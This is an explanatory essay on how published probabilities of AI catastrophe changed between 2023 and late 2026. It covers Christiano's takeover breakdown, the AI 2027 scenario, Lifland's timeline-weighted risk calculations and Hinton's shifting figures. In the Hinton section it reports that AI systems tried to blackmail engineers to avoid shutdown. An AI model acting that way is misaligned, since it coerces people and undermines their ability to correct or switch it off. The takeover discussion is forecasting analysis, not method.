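# Did reasoning models and shorter timelines raise the AI risk estimates of 2023?

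## The estimates of 2023 and what changed afterwards

In 2023 many AI researchers, forecasters and company heads publicly estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe for humanity. On the whole, those estimates did not rise again after 2024, even though AI systems learned to reason at length and carry out long tasks by themselves, and many of the same people came to expect human-level AI sooner. Expected dates moved much further than risk figures. Where somebody did give a higher figure in 2025 or 2026, it often covered a different event or deadline, or the new technology was not clearly the reason for the increase.

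### What a P(doom) figure is

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The term developed on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in rationality and AI, where a comment from 2009 seems to contain its first use. The number is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

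Most people who explain how they reached their estimates use one of two methods. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of published figures last edited in December 2023, includes an example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. He gave a 65 percent chance that powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070, 80 percent that there are strong incentives to build them, and 40 percent that alignment (making a system pursue the goals its builders intend) is much harder than building systems without it. He then gave 65 percent for a very damaging failure, 40 percent for that failure growing until it disempowers humanity, and 95 percent for this amounting to an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent. The forecaster Peter Wildeford instead divided the century into scenarios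 and added up the probabilities of the bad ones, which came to about 25 percent. Seven of those percentage points come from a future in which AI is broadly aligned with human values and the catastrophe is the abuse of animals or digital minds, which many other people would not count as doom.

Estimates differ in both the event they describe and the deadline they set. Some people give the probability that the catastrophe happens before a stated year, such as 2100. Others name no year, and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that the missing time horizon makes the entries hard to compare. The wording of the event matters too. In a March 2023 blog post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, gave two estimates that could each be taken as his P(doom). He put about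 2 percent on the generative AI race playing a central causal role in human extinction. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century at far more than 2 percent, and expected AI to be involved somehow if it came.

### The list of March 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Later that March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In May, a one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories, according to the web page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, included John Schulman, who helped design ChatGPT, and Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft. After people of that standing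 had publicly called the risk real, journalists and podcast hosts widely asked how likely it was. The same web page objects to assigning a P(doom), although it belongs to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose argument is among the most alarmed in print.

The most convenient baseline is Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), published on 13 March, the day before GPT-4 was released. In it the blogger Scott Alexander, whose own estimate was about 33 percent, listed the range of opinion among people already worried about AI. Six of the entries belong to named people.

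| Person | Figure on the list | Event behind the figure | Had it risen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% | AI race central to human extinction | No: first figure stated |
| William MacAskill, philosopher | 3% | Misaligned AI takes over this century | No: repeated from a 2022 book |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 10–20% | Not given on the list | Unclear: the 2019 figure measured something else |
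| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% | Misaligned AI takes over this century | No: repeated from 2022 |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy | 50% | "A somewhat related question" | Unclear |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | over 90% | AGI kills everyone | No: close to 100% in 2022 |

AGI, in the last row, stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Alexander added that the list misleadingly made everyone except Yudkowsky look moderate. Others also had very high estimates, but Alexander had trouble thinking of any who were both well known and on record with a number.

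None of the six is a documented case of someone raising an estimate in response to ChatGPT. Aaronson gave his almost by accident. He had written in an earlier post that he might accept a 0.02 chance of catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this for a forecast, and when another blogger asked him to defend it, he replied with the 2 percent figure. MacAskill, Lifland and Yudkowsky had all published before ChatGPT existed. The list leaves out the people whose alarm was new in 2023, most notably Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

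Christiano's estimates are hard to compare over time because they answer different questions. The 10 percent in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview of August 2019, measured how much worse the future is in expectation because of failures to align AI. That is a loss of value and not the probability of an event, so the 10 to 20 percent of 2023 can't be read as a modest increase on it. In April 2023 Christiano published a full breakdown, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out in diagrams. It gives 22 percent for an AI takeover, made up of 15 percent for systems that humans build and 7 percent for still smarter systems that those systems build. It gives 20 percent for the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI, with 9 of the 20 points coming from causes other than takeover, such as a more destructive war. It gives 46 percent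 for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future, by whatever route, within the same ten years. A newspaper headline in early May put the chance of doom at 50 percent, about three times the figure on Alexander's list seven weeks earlier, but only because it answered a different question.

### From o1 to late 2026

The AI systems that informed the 2023 estimates answered questions immediately. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI reported that o1 scored among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad,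 and was more accurate than people with doctorates on a set of hard science questions. It announced a stronger successor, o3, that December. The speed of these advances impressed people as much as the scores did, since it suggested a second way to improve models besides making them larger.

In 2025 came agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Early examples such as OpenAI's Operator were clumsy. Programmers adopted coding agents more readily than the public did assistants that order groceries.

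The best-known forecast of the period was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It told the next few years as a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before; Lifland and Alexander, both from the 2023 list, were co-authors. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. In the story, unreliable agents in 2025 give way to coding agents that greatly speed up AI research in 2027. AI passes the human level in the middle of that year and becomes far more capable than people by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and the team recommended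 neither, saying that their aim was accuracy. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* puts Kokotajlo's median at 2028 and the others' between the later 2020s and the early 2030s, and suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The two endings also don't give the probability of a catastrophe. The scenario describes one way to a catastrophe in detail, and someone can find it entirely plausible without changing their P(doom).

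*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the figure to roughly 75 percent in July. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved its expected dates earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed them in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded on 10 November that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This can be consistent with the 75 percent grade, which covered a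 range of measurable predictions, because the five months concern only how far AI speeds up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think it likely that 2027 will bring an AI system so good at research that a company would sooner rely on copies of it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent, provided nobody deliberately slows development down.

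By late 2026, P(doom) was no longer a specialist's term. That September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the panic that followed and the large leaps AI had made in a single year in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research. If advances in capability raise risk estimates, those between 2023 and late 2026 should have raised them a great deal.

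### What counts as a second rise

A change counts as a second rise only if the same person or panel gave two dated figures for the same event and deadline, one from before o1 and a higher one from after it, and stated a reason for the change. The reason is needed because companies also raced harder, governments changed course, and alignment research had successes and failures, any of which could raise a figure independently of reasoning models. A panel's membership must also stay roughly the same, because otherwise the median can shift even if nobody has changed their mind.

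Two estimates that Lifland gave in 2022 show how comparing answers to different questions can mislead. The 35 percent on Alexander's list covers takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. The other estimate, about 50 percent, from a post of 15 September by elifland (2022) in *Forecasting thread*, covers existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, at any time. Lifland had not become 15 points more worried, because the second question was broader. About 17 of the 50 points came from cases in which AGI arrives after 2060, and some of those catastrophes would presumably happen after 2100, outside the scope of the first estimate. If the 35 percent had appeared in 2023 and the 50 percent in 2026, readers could very easily have attributed the difference to o1.

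Carlsmith's estimates can be compared directly because both are for the same catastrophe by the same year, 2070. They rose from 5 percent in 2021 to more than 10 percent in 2022. Such comparable pairs are rare. AI Impacts lists estimates from Katja Grace, a researcher who runs surveys of AI experts, of 7 percent in 2022 and 19 percent in 2023, but the first is for AI destroying the world and the second is for a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control most thinking work.

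Even a matched pair of estimates should be compared with some care, because the figures are noisy. Christiano wrote of perhaps saying 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without any new evidence. If someone whose answers vary that much goes from 15 to 20 percent, the change is probably not meaningful. Sometimes there is no second number to compare. According to the statement that accompanied Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board in September 2026, permanent loss of control is the expected result if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment. This cannot be compared with the 22 percent in the 2023 breakdown, although it sounds graver, because the statement gives no probability that people will build superintelligence under those conditions.

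Percentages can understate how much a very pessimistic person's view has changed. Going from 90 to 99 percent looks like a small step, but it multiplies the odds by eleven, while going from 10 to 50 percent multiplies them by only nine. Yudkowsky was close to certain in 2022, so even a lot of bad news could hardly have raised his estimate.

An unchanged figure is also weak evidence. People repeat the number they are known for, and newspapers reprint old ones as if they were current. Two changes may also cancel out. Someone who now expects AGI ten years earlier, but thinks alignment is easier than it looked in 2023, may arrive at the same 20 percent.

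## How a shorter timeline enters a risk estimate

A person's P(doom) depends on their timeline, which is their probability distribution over the year AGI arrives, and on how dangerous they think AGI will be once it exists. News that AGI is closer shortens the timeline, but it raises the expected danger only if they think an early arrival is riskier than a late one.

To see how the two combine, divide the future into periods in which AGI might arrive. For each period, take the probability that AGI arrives then and multiply it by the conditional risk, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe given arrival in that period. The total risk is the sum of these products:

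R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each w is an arrival probability and each r is a conditional risk. The arrival probabilities add up to 100 percent once they include the chance that AGI never comes, which contributes no risk. (The formula ignores catastrophes from AI that falls short of AGI.)

News can therefore raise the total in two ways. It can move probability towards periods with a higher conditional risk, or it can raise the conditional risk within a period, for instance because alignment turns out to be harder than people thought. If w′ and r′ are the values after the news, the change splits exactly into a part for each:

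R′ − R = Σ(w′ᵢ − wᵢ)rᵢ + Σw′ᵢ(r′ᵢ − rᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the effect of the new timeline at the old level of danger, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the new level of danger. If somebody is sure that AGI will come eventually and thinks it equally dangerous whenever it comes, the left-hand sum is zero, so bringing AGI forward by twenty years does not change that person's risk estimate with no deadline.

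Even before ChatGPT, funders of AI safety work treated when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe as separate questions. In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change the fund's assumptions. Nick Beckstead's own estimates were 20 percent for AGI by 2043, 60 percent for AGI by 2100, and 15 percent for a catastrophe through loss of control, conditional on AGI by 2070. An entrant who moved the 2043 figure above 75 percent would have won the largest prize without changing the 15 percent estimate. If that 15 percent also applied to AGI arriving before 2043, the implied risk by that year would have risen from 3 percent to more than 11 percent. The fund's backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt before the contest closed. Open Philanthropy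 ran a successor in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes and nearly the same two questions.

### Lifland's forecast of September 2022

Eli Lifland estimated every term in the sum. He knew of no survey that asked how the risk depends on when AGI arrives, so he started a forum thread on the question and posted his own forecast, which he labelled exploratory.

Lifland began from an overall risk of about 50 percent and divided the other 50 percent among three kinds of worlds. He gave 10 points to worlds where alignment is fairly easy and common-sense efforts are enough. Another 20 went to worlds where researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs. The last 20 went to worlds where such work succeeds because governments or companies coordinate to slow down. Extra years hardly matter if alignment is easy. Lifland thought they would matter most where success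 depends on technical work, since they give the field time to grow, though he noted that a longer wait might not mean more time with the powerful systems that researchers most need to study. He was unsure whether extra years would help or hurt coordination. They would probably bring more warning shots (accidents serious enough to alarm people without ending in catastrophe), but the companies in the lead by then might care less about alignment than the leading companies of 2022.

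He concluded that timelines matter "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount", and expressed this as a conditional risk that falls by five percentage points from each period to the next. The table shows his figures alongside a hypothetical shorter timeline, which is not anyone's forecast.

| AGI arrives | Conditional risk | Lifland's arrival probability | Contribution to total | Invented arrival probability | Contribution to total |
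|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 | 0% | 0 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8 | 45% | 27 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4 | 30% | 16.5 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | 15% | 7.5 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 55.5% |

The invented timeline moves the median arrival date from about 2050 to about 2032, if arrivals are spread evenly within each period. Although this is a drastic change, the total risk rises by only five points, because Lifland already expected AGI to come at some point and thought it nearly as dangerous in 2050 as in 2030. Even if AGI were certain to arrive between 2025 and 2030, the total would rise only to 60 percent, the conditional risk for that period.

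That ceiling can help show why someone's estimate rose. If Lifland had later announced an open-ended figure of 75 percent, earlier arrival could not have explained the whole increase, and he must also have come to think AGI more dangerous. A small drop in conditional risk can also cancel the effect of a shorter timeline. On the invented timeline, lowering every conditional risk by five percentage points brings the total back to 50.5 percent.

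### What a deadline does

The same change has a very different effect on the estimate when the question has a deadline. Suppose Lifland had given the probability of a catastrophe before 2040, and that a catastrophe, if it comes, closely follows the arrival of AGI. Then only the rows up to 2040 count. His original arrival probabilities give about 21 percent, and the invented ones give 43.5 percent. The estimate roughly doubles, although the danger assumed for AGI in each period is unchanged.

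| Catastrophe before | Lifland's timeline | Invented timeline | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5.5% | 27% | 5.0 |
| 2040 | 20.9% | 43.5% | 2.1 |
| 2060 | 33.4% | 51% | 1.5 |
| No deadline | 50.5% | 55.5% | 1.1 |

Many published estimates cover the period up to 2100. Under Lifland's conditional risks, an estimate for 2100 would fall between the bottom two rows, so even shortening the timeline by almost two decades would multiply it by less than 1.5. But an estimate for the next ten years can increase several-fold simply because AGI now seems likely to arrive in that time.

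Believing that AGI is more dangerous can't raise a risk estimate for a near date as much as a shorter timeline can. Lifland gave AGI a 37 percent chance of arriving before 2040. If he had kept that timeline and decided that AGI was certain to be fatal, his estimate of the risk by 2040 would have risen only to 37 percent, below the 43.5 percent that comes from the shorter timeline alone.

Catastrophe may not follow soon after AGI arrives, and Lifland himself doubted that assumption. When a reader asked whether his numbers implied that misaligned AGI always ends in existential catastrophe, he replied that humanity very likely has to solve alignment at some point, but that he was not confident the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause such a catastrophe. If the catastrophe comes five years after AGI, half of the arrivals in the 2030s are too late to count towards a 2040 deadline. The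 original estimate then drops to about 13 percent and the shorter-timeline estimate to about 35 percent, so the delay makes the proportional increase between them larger.

The effect of a shorter timeline also depends on whether the danger comes from a single event or builds up for as long as humanity is exposed to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first a step risk and the second, which includes the risk of an asteroid strike, a state risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes superintelligence as a step risk, on the grounds that its arrival either ends in catastrophe or produces an aligned system able to remove further dangers. The calculations above make a similar assumption. If powerful AI instead carried a steady annual risk, its arrival in 2030 rather than 2060 would add thirty years of exposure before 2100, and a shorter timeline would raise the 2100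 figure by more than the table suggests.

Lifland's own answers show how a deadline affects a risk estimate, without invented numbers. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which Joseph Carlsmith added to a public list of reviews in October 2022, Lifland estimated a roughly 35 to 40 percent chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI by 2070. This is consistent with his 50 percent estimate with no deadline, because the figures in his thread imply 33 percent by 2060, which leaves only a few points to add for the following decade.

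Estimates conditional on AGI change least when timelines shorten. Lifland's numbers imply a 56 percent risk if AGI arrives before 2040, and the shorter timeline raises this to 58 percent only because it makes arrival in the late 2020s more likely, when he thought the danger was a little greater. Beckstead's 15 percent is also conditional on AGI. Someone who now expects AGI ten years sooner may be consistent in leaving such an estimate unchanged.

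### People who were already sure, and people who doubted AGI would come

A shorter timeline can raise a person's risk estimate less if they already expected AGI to arrive by the deadline. If the conditional risk from AGI is the same whenever it arrives, the risk by a deadline is that conditional risk times the probability that AGI arrives by then. Someone who already gave arrival a 95 percent chance can therefore raise their estimate by only about a twentieth, while someone who gave it a 10 percent chance can raise theirs tenfold.

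Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published answers that show both cases. The reviewers gave their own probabilities for the six steps of his argument, beginning with the chance that powerful planning systems become feasible by 2070. Two of them reached the same overall risk of 2 percent by very different paths. An anonymous software engineer at an AI research team was 90 percent sure that the systems would become feasible, but thought them unlikely to cause a very damaging failure. The philosopher David Wallace gave feasibility 10 percent and was much more worried about what such systems would do. If both had become certain of arrival by 2070 and kept their other answers, the engineer's estimate would have risen to about 2.5 percent and Wallace's to about 17. (Wallace gave no number for the last step, whether disempowerment amounts to a catastrophe,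 so the 17 counts it as certain.)

Some sceptics' estimates would stay low without their doubt about timelines, even when they list it as a main objection. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a 25 percent chance that the relevant AI systems would be feasible by 2070, and put the overall risk at 0.5 percent. If feasibility were certain, his other answers would give about 2 percent, still well under Carlsmith's 5, and Ben Garfinkel's estimate would rise from 0.4 percent to a little over 1. Both thought people were likely to correct misaligned systems before those systems took over, which a shorter timeline does not by itself refute. The philosopher David Thorstad already considered the systems 75 percent likely but still put the overall risk at 0.00002 percent, because he found permanent disempowerment so implausible.

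In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at about 10 percent. He started from roughly even odds that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century, which implies a risk of about 20 percent if it does arrive. In July 2026, Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of science, was 2038. If we assume that this median goes with a 90 percent chance of arrival before 2100, the same 20 percent risk would give a total of 18 percent, almost twice the book's figure, without any new worry about alignment. This inference combines two rather different definitions of advanced AI, and Ord may well have changed his mind about the 20 percent. He also warned in the book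 that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so even a doubling would fall within his original margin of error.

### How much people thought timing mattered

Lifland's estimates had a mild slope of five points per period. Dozens of readers of his thread entered their own conditional risks. Joel Becker gave 10 percent for arrival between 2025 and 2030 and 9 percent for arrival after 2060, the closest anyone came to saying that timing makes no difference. Oliver Habryka's answers were also nearly flat but much higher, falling from 92 percent for the earliest period to 87 percent for 2040 to 2060. So people who think timing makes little difference can have very low or very high estimates of risk.

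Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also opened the question in October 2022, as *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022). The forecasts there put the risk at 50 percent if AGI arrives before 2030, 28 percent if it arrives in the 2030s, 16 percent if it arrives in the two decades after that, and 15 percent if it arrives in the rest of the century. The risk falls much more steeply with later arrival than it does in Lifland's estimates.

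The next table combines several sets of answers with the two timelines used above. Using the same change of dates for every forecaster isolates the effect of the slope. The totals are not the forecasters' own P(doom)s, because each forecaster had their own timeline.

| Forecaster | Risk if AGI arrives 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 | Total on Lifland's timeline | Total on invented timeline |
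|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tamera | 67% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 29% | 49% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 61% | 76% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 28% | 16% | 15% | 22% | 35% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Quintin Pope | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| sbowman | 18% | 15% | 35% | 45% | 32% | 22% |

The shorter timeline adds 20 points to the open-ended estimate of the reader called tamera, four times as many as it adds to Lifland's, and less than one point to Pope's. It lowers sbowman's estimate by almost ten points, because sbowman thought AGI more dangerous if it came after 2040 than before. Another reader, matthew.vandermerwe, put the risk at 36 percent if AGI arrived in the late 2020s and 63 percent if it arrived after 2060. Neither answer came with a published reason, and only a small minority answered this way. Their answers show that a shorter timeline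 needn't raise a risk estimate, even for somebody who thinks timing very important.

These entries were voluntary, on a forum whose readers already took the danger seriously, and Kokotajlo accidentally voted twice. The thread did not define AGI, so some of the differences may come from people imagining different systems. The entries are weak evidence of what experts in general believed, but they do show how widely thoughtful people differed on the slope.

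If the risk falls by s percentage points for every year that AGI is delayed, bringing the average arrival date forward by n years raises an open-ended risk estimate by s × n points. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* contains a guess at this slope. It starts with a 50 percent risk for superintelligence created in 2022 and subtracts about one point for each further year of alignment research, so an arrival ten years earlier would add about ten points. The rule fails for very late dates, since on those numbers the risk would reach zero around 2072. Lifland's answers imply a slope of a little under half a point per year between the late 2020s and 2050, and Kokotajlo's imply nearly two.

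Nobody has measured how much the risk changes with each year of timeline. The paper's figure of one point a year is an order-of-magnitude guess, which it supports by assuming that alignment would take about fifty years to solve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers it quite likely that the risk of AI takeover is lower on longer timelines, but this gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

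Every calculation that changes the arrival dates but keeps the conditional risks fixed has another problem, because the risk someone assigns to a date depends on how they think AGI would come to arrive then. One participant in the thread, who expected AGI very soon, was surprised to have given such high risks for late arrival. This person had often said, and still believed, that things would probably turn out all right if Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose median was then about 2040, was right about timelines. But for someone who expects AGI within a few years, arrival in 2042 means that something strange has happened in the meantime. The participant's example was a frightening accident in 2025 followed by a fifteen-year ban, which ends when North Korea builds AGI with cheap and plentiful computing power. In Cotra's view, AGI in 2042 would follow from steady progress. The two could agree completely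 about how dangerous each of those worlds would be and still give different conditional risks for 2042.

The problem also arises in the opposite direction, which matters for the years after 2024. When Lifland estimated a 60 percent risk if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, he thought such an early arrival only 8 percent likely, and it would presumably have taken a surprising breakthrough. Someone who now thinks it the most likely outcome, after watching reasoning models and agents improve release by release, is imagining a different route to AGI. That route might be safer because people saw it coming, or more dangerous because of the race that came with it. Either way, that person would need a new estimate of the risk instead of reusing Lifland's 60 percent.

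## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio: growing alarm about speed, no clear second rise

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the most prominent scientists to become publicly alarmed about AI in 2023, and both still warn about how fast it is advancing. Neither has clearly raised his estimate of the risk. Hinton gave a range of 10 to 20 percent before the first reasoning model came out and still does, though he now expects the danger sooner. Bengio gave his estimate of 20 percent in 2023, and in January 2026 he said he had become much more optimistic.

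### Hinton before the first reasoning model

At first Hinton would not give a number. When a CBS interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and put it somewhere between zero and 100 percent, then added that it was "not inconceivable" (transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). Fortune (2023) reported that in May he told Reuters AI might be a more urgent problem than climate change, a comparison that gives no probability for either.

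Later news reports treat a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within thirty years as Hinton's starting point. They do not say when he first gave that estimate, so it is an unreliable baseline for 2023.

Two higher numbers followed in June 2024. On June 14, BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported even odds that AI would become cleverer than people, not that it would kill them. On June 27, in a question session at METR, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50 percent. He said he did not usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that an estimate that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be about 10 to 20 percent. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless they cover different periods or he was speaking loosely, because AI can hardly be more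 likely to destroy humanity by outsmarting it than to outsmart it at all.

The METR answer contains two estimates, and publications tend to quote only one. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" and leaves out his adjusted range of 10 to 20 percent, while Axios gave only that range in September 2026. A reader who saw the Axios figure first and then the higher one could easily conclude that Hinton's estimate had tripled.

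The answer also makes "10 to 20" a poor guide to changes in Hinton's own view, because the range is partly an average of other people's opinions. Suppose his colleagues average 5 percent, and he gives their estimate a weight of seven ninths and his own 50 percent a weight of two ninths. The combined estimate is 15 percent. If his own estimate then rose to 70 percent and theirs did not change, the combined estimate would be about 19 percent, and he could still truthfully say "10 to 20". The weights are invented, but any averaging of this kind makes a change in one person's view look smaller. The public figure can also move when only his colleagues have changed their minds.

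### The BBC interview of December 2024

The best-known evidence that Hinton raised his estimate is an interview on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme on 27 December 2024. o1 had been out for three months, so a jump then would have strongly suggested that reasoning models had influenced him.

When the interviewer asked whether Hinton had changed his estimate of a 10 percent chance within thirty years, he replied, "Not really, 10 to 20." The interviewer pointed out that this was higher, and Hinton said, "If anything." He explained that people have never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. He could think of very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, apart from a baby controlling its mother, which he said had taken a lot of evolution. He said people will be like three-year-olds compared with future AI.

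He began by denying that he had changed his mind, and the range he gave includes his old figure. "If anything" most naturally means that if his estimate had moved at all, it had moved up. The argument that followed does not depend on anything that happened in 2024, and he could have made it before ChatGPT existed.

Hinton also said in the interview that AI was developing much faster than he had expected. The opening sentence of Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* combined this with a report that he believed the chances of extinction were growing, which made the speed look like the cause of a higher estimate. A technology news site headlined the story *‘Godfather of AI’ Revises His Odds of AI Destroying Humanity* (2024), although the article includes the "Not really".

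Hinton had already given the range of 10 to 20 percent at the METR session in June, six months before the BBC interview and more than two months before the release of o1. Reasoning models therefore did not cause his move from 10 percent to that range, and the December interview does not count as a second rise.

### Hinton in 2025 and 2026

Hinton's range has hardly changed since, but the event and the deadline attached to it have.

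| Date | Occasion | Event | Deadline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | METR session | Existential threat | None stated | Over 50% (own view); 10–20% (adjusted) |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| April 2025 | CBS | AI takes over | None stated | 10–20% |
| July 2025 | Public session | Catastrophic outcomes | 20 years | 20%, in a paraphrase |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | AI kills everyone | Possibly 10 years | 10% |
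| October 2026 | *Guardian* interview | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" | 10–20%, restated by a reporter |

Of Hinton's interviews, the one with CBS in April 2025 was the most likely to show an effect of the new technology on his estimate. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that Hinton said AI had developed even faster than he expected, singled out the acceleration of agents as scary, and thought AGI could arrive in ten years or less. He still gave a range of 10 to 20 percent, which he called a "wild guess", but this time it was for AI taking control away from people. That is broader than extinction, since a takeover might leave many people alive. If he still held his December estimate for extinction, his estimate for takeover should have been at least as high and probably higher. His use of the same range for both suggests that he does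 not distinguish the two events very finely.

Only one of Hinton's estimates, from July 2025, could be read as a rise. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a written summary of a session with Hinton, reports that he estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within twenty years. If the danger were spread evenly over time, that would mean about 28 percent in thirty years, well above the range he gave the BBC. According to the summary, he also argued that AI systems already behave worryingly, for instance by trying to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown. Agents produce this sort of evidence, which was mostly absent with the chatbots of 2023. But the figure is a paraphrase, "catastrophic outcomes" may well cover more than extinction, and Hinton gave lower estimates both before and after, so this summary alone is not enough to establish a rise.

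By 2026 Hinton was talking more about dates. In June, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reported that he expected beings much smarter than people soon. Hinton appeared on *Newsnight* on 9 September, in the week when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the public argument about extinction. According to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on Business Insider's coverage, he said that 10 percent was not an unreasonable guess at the chance of AI wiping out humanity and that 1 percent would be a silly one, though nobody really knew how to make such a guess. He used to think a catastrophe might happen in thirty to fifty years, later in ten to twenty, and now in perhaps ten or even fewer.

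The presenter had asked Hinton about a warning from Anthropic of a more than 10 percent chance within the next decade. Hinton was in effect agreeing with someone else's number, and it is unclear whether he also meant to adopt its deadline. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) mentions the decade in a headline that names Hinton, but its subheading attributes the claim to the Anthropic researcher.

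If Hinton did mean ten years, he could believe in both a 10 percent chance within ten years and a 10 to 20 percent chance within thirty without thinking AI any more dangerous than he did in 2024, although the first sounds much worse. His older timeline of ten to twenty years and his newer one of ten or fewer both fit inside the thirty years he discussed with the BBC, so moving from one to the other raises only the ten-year figure. His answers follow this pattern closely, with the percentage holding steady as the date moves nearer.

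Hinton's dates moved less after 2024 than his *Newsnight* answer suggests. The thirty to fifty years appear to be his old estimate for AI becoming smarter than people, which he had already abandoned when he left Google in 2023. He also told CBS "ten years or less" in April 2025. Repeating that answer seventeen months later puts the date slightly later, at 2036 instead of 2035. Reasoning models may therefore have contributed only to the earlier change, when his estimate fell from ten to twenty years to just ten, some time before April 2025. Hinton did not explain on *Newsnight* why his estimate had shortened, and the report instead cited the billions that companies have spent on larger models.

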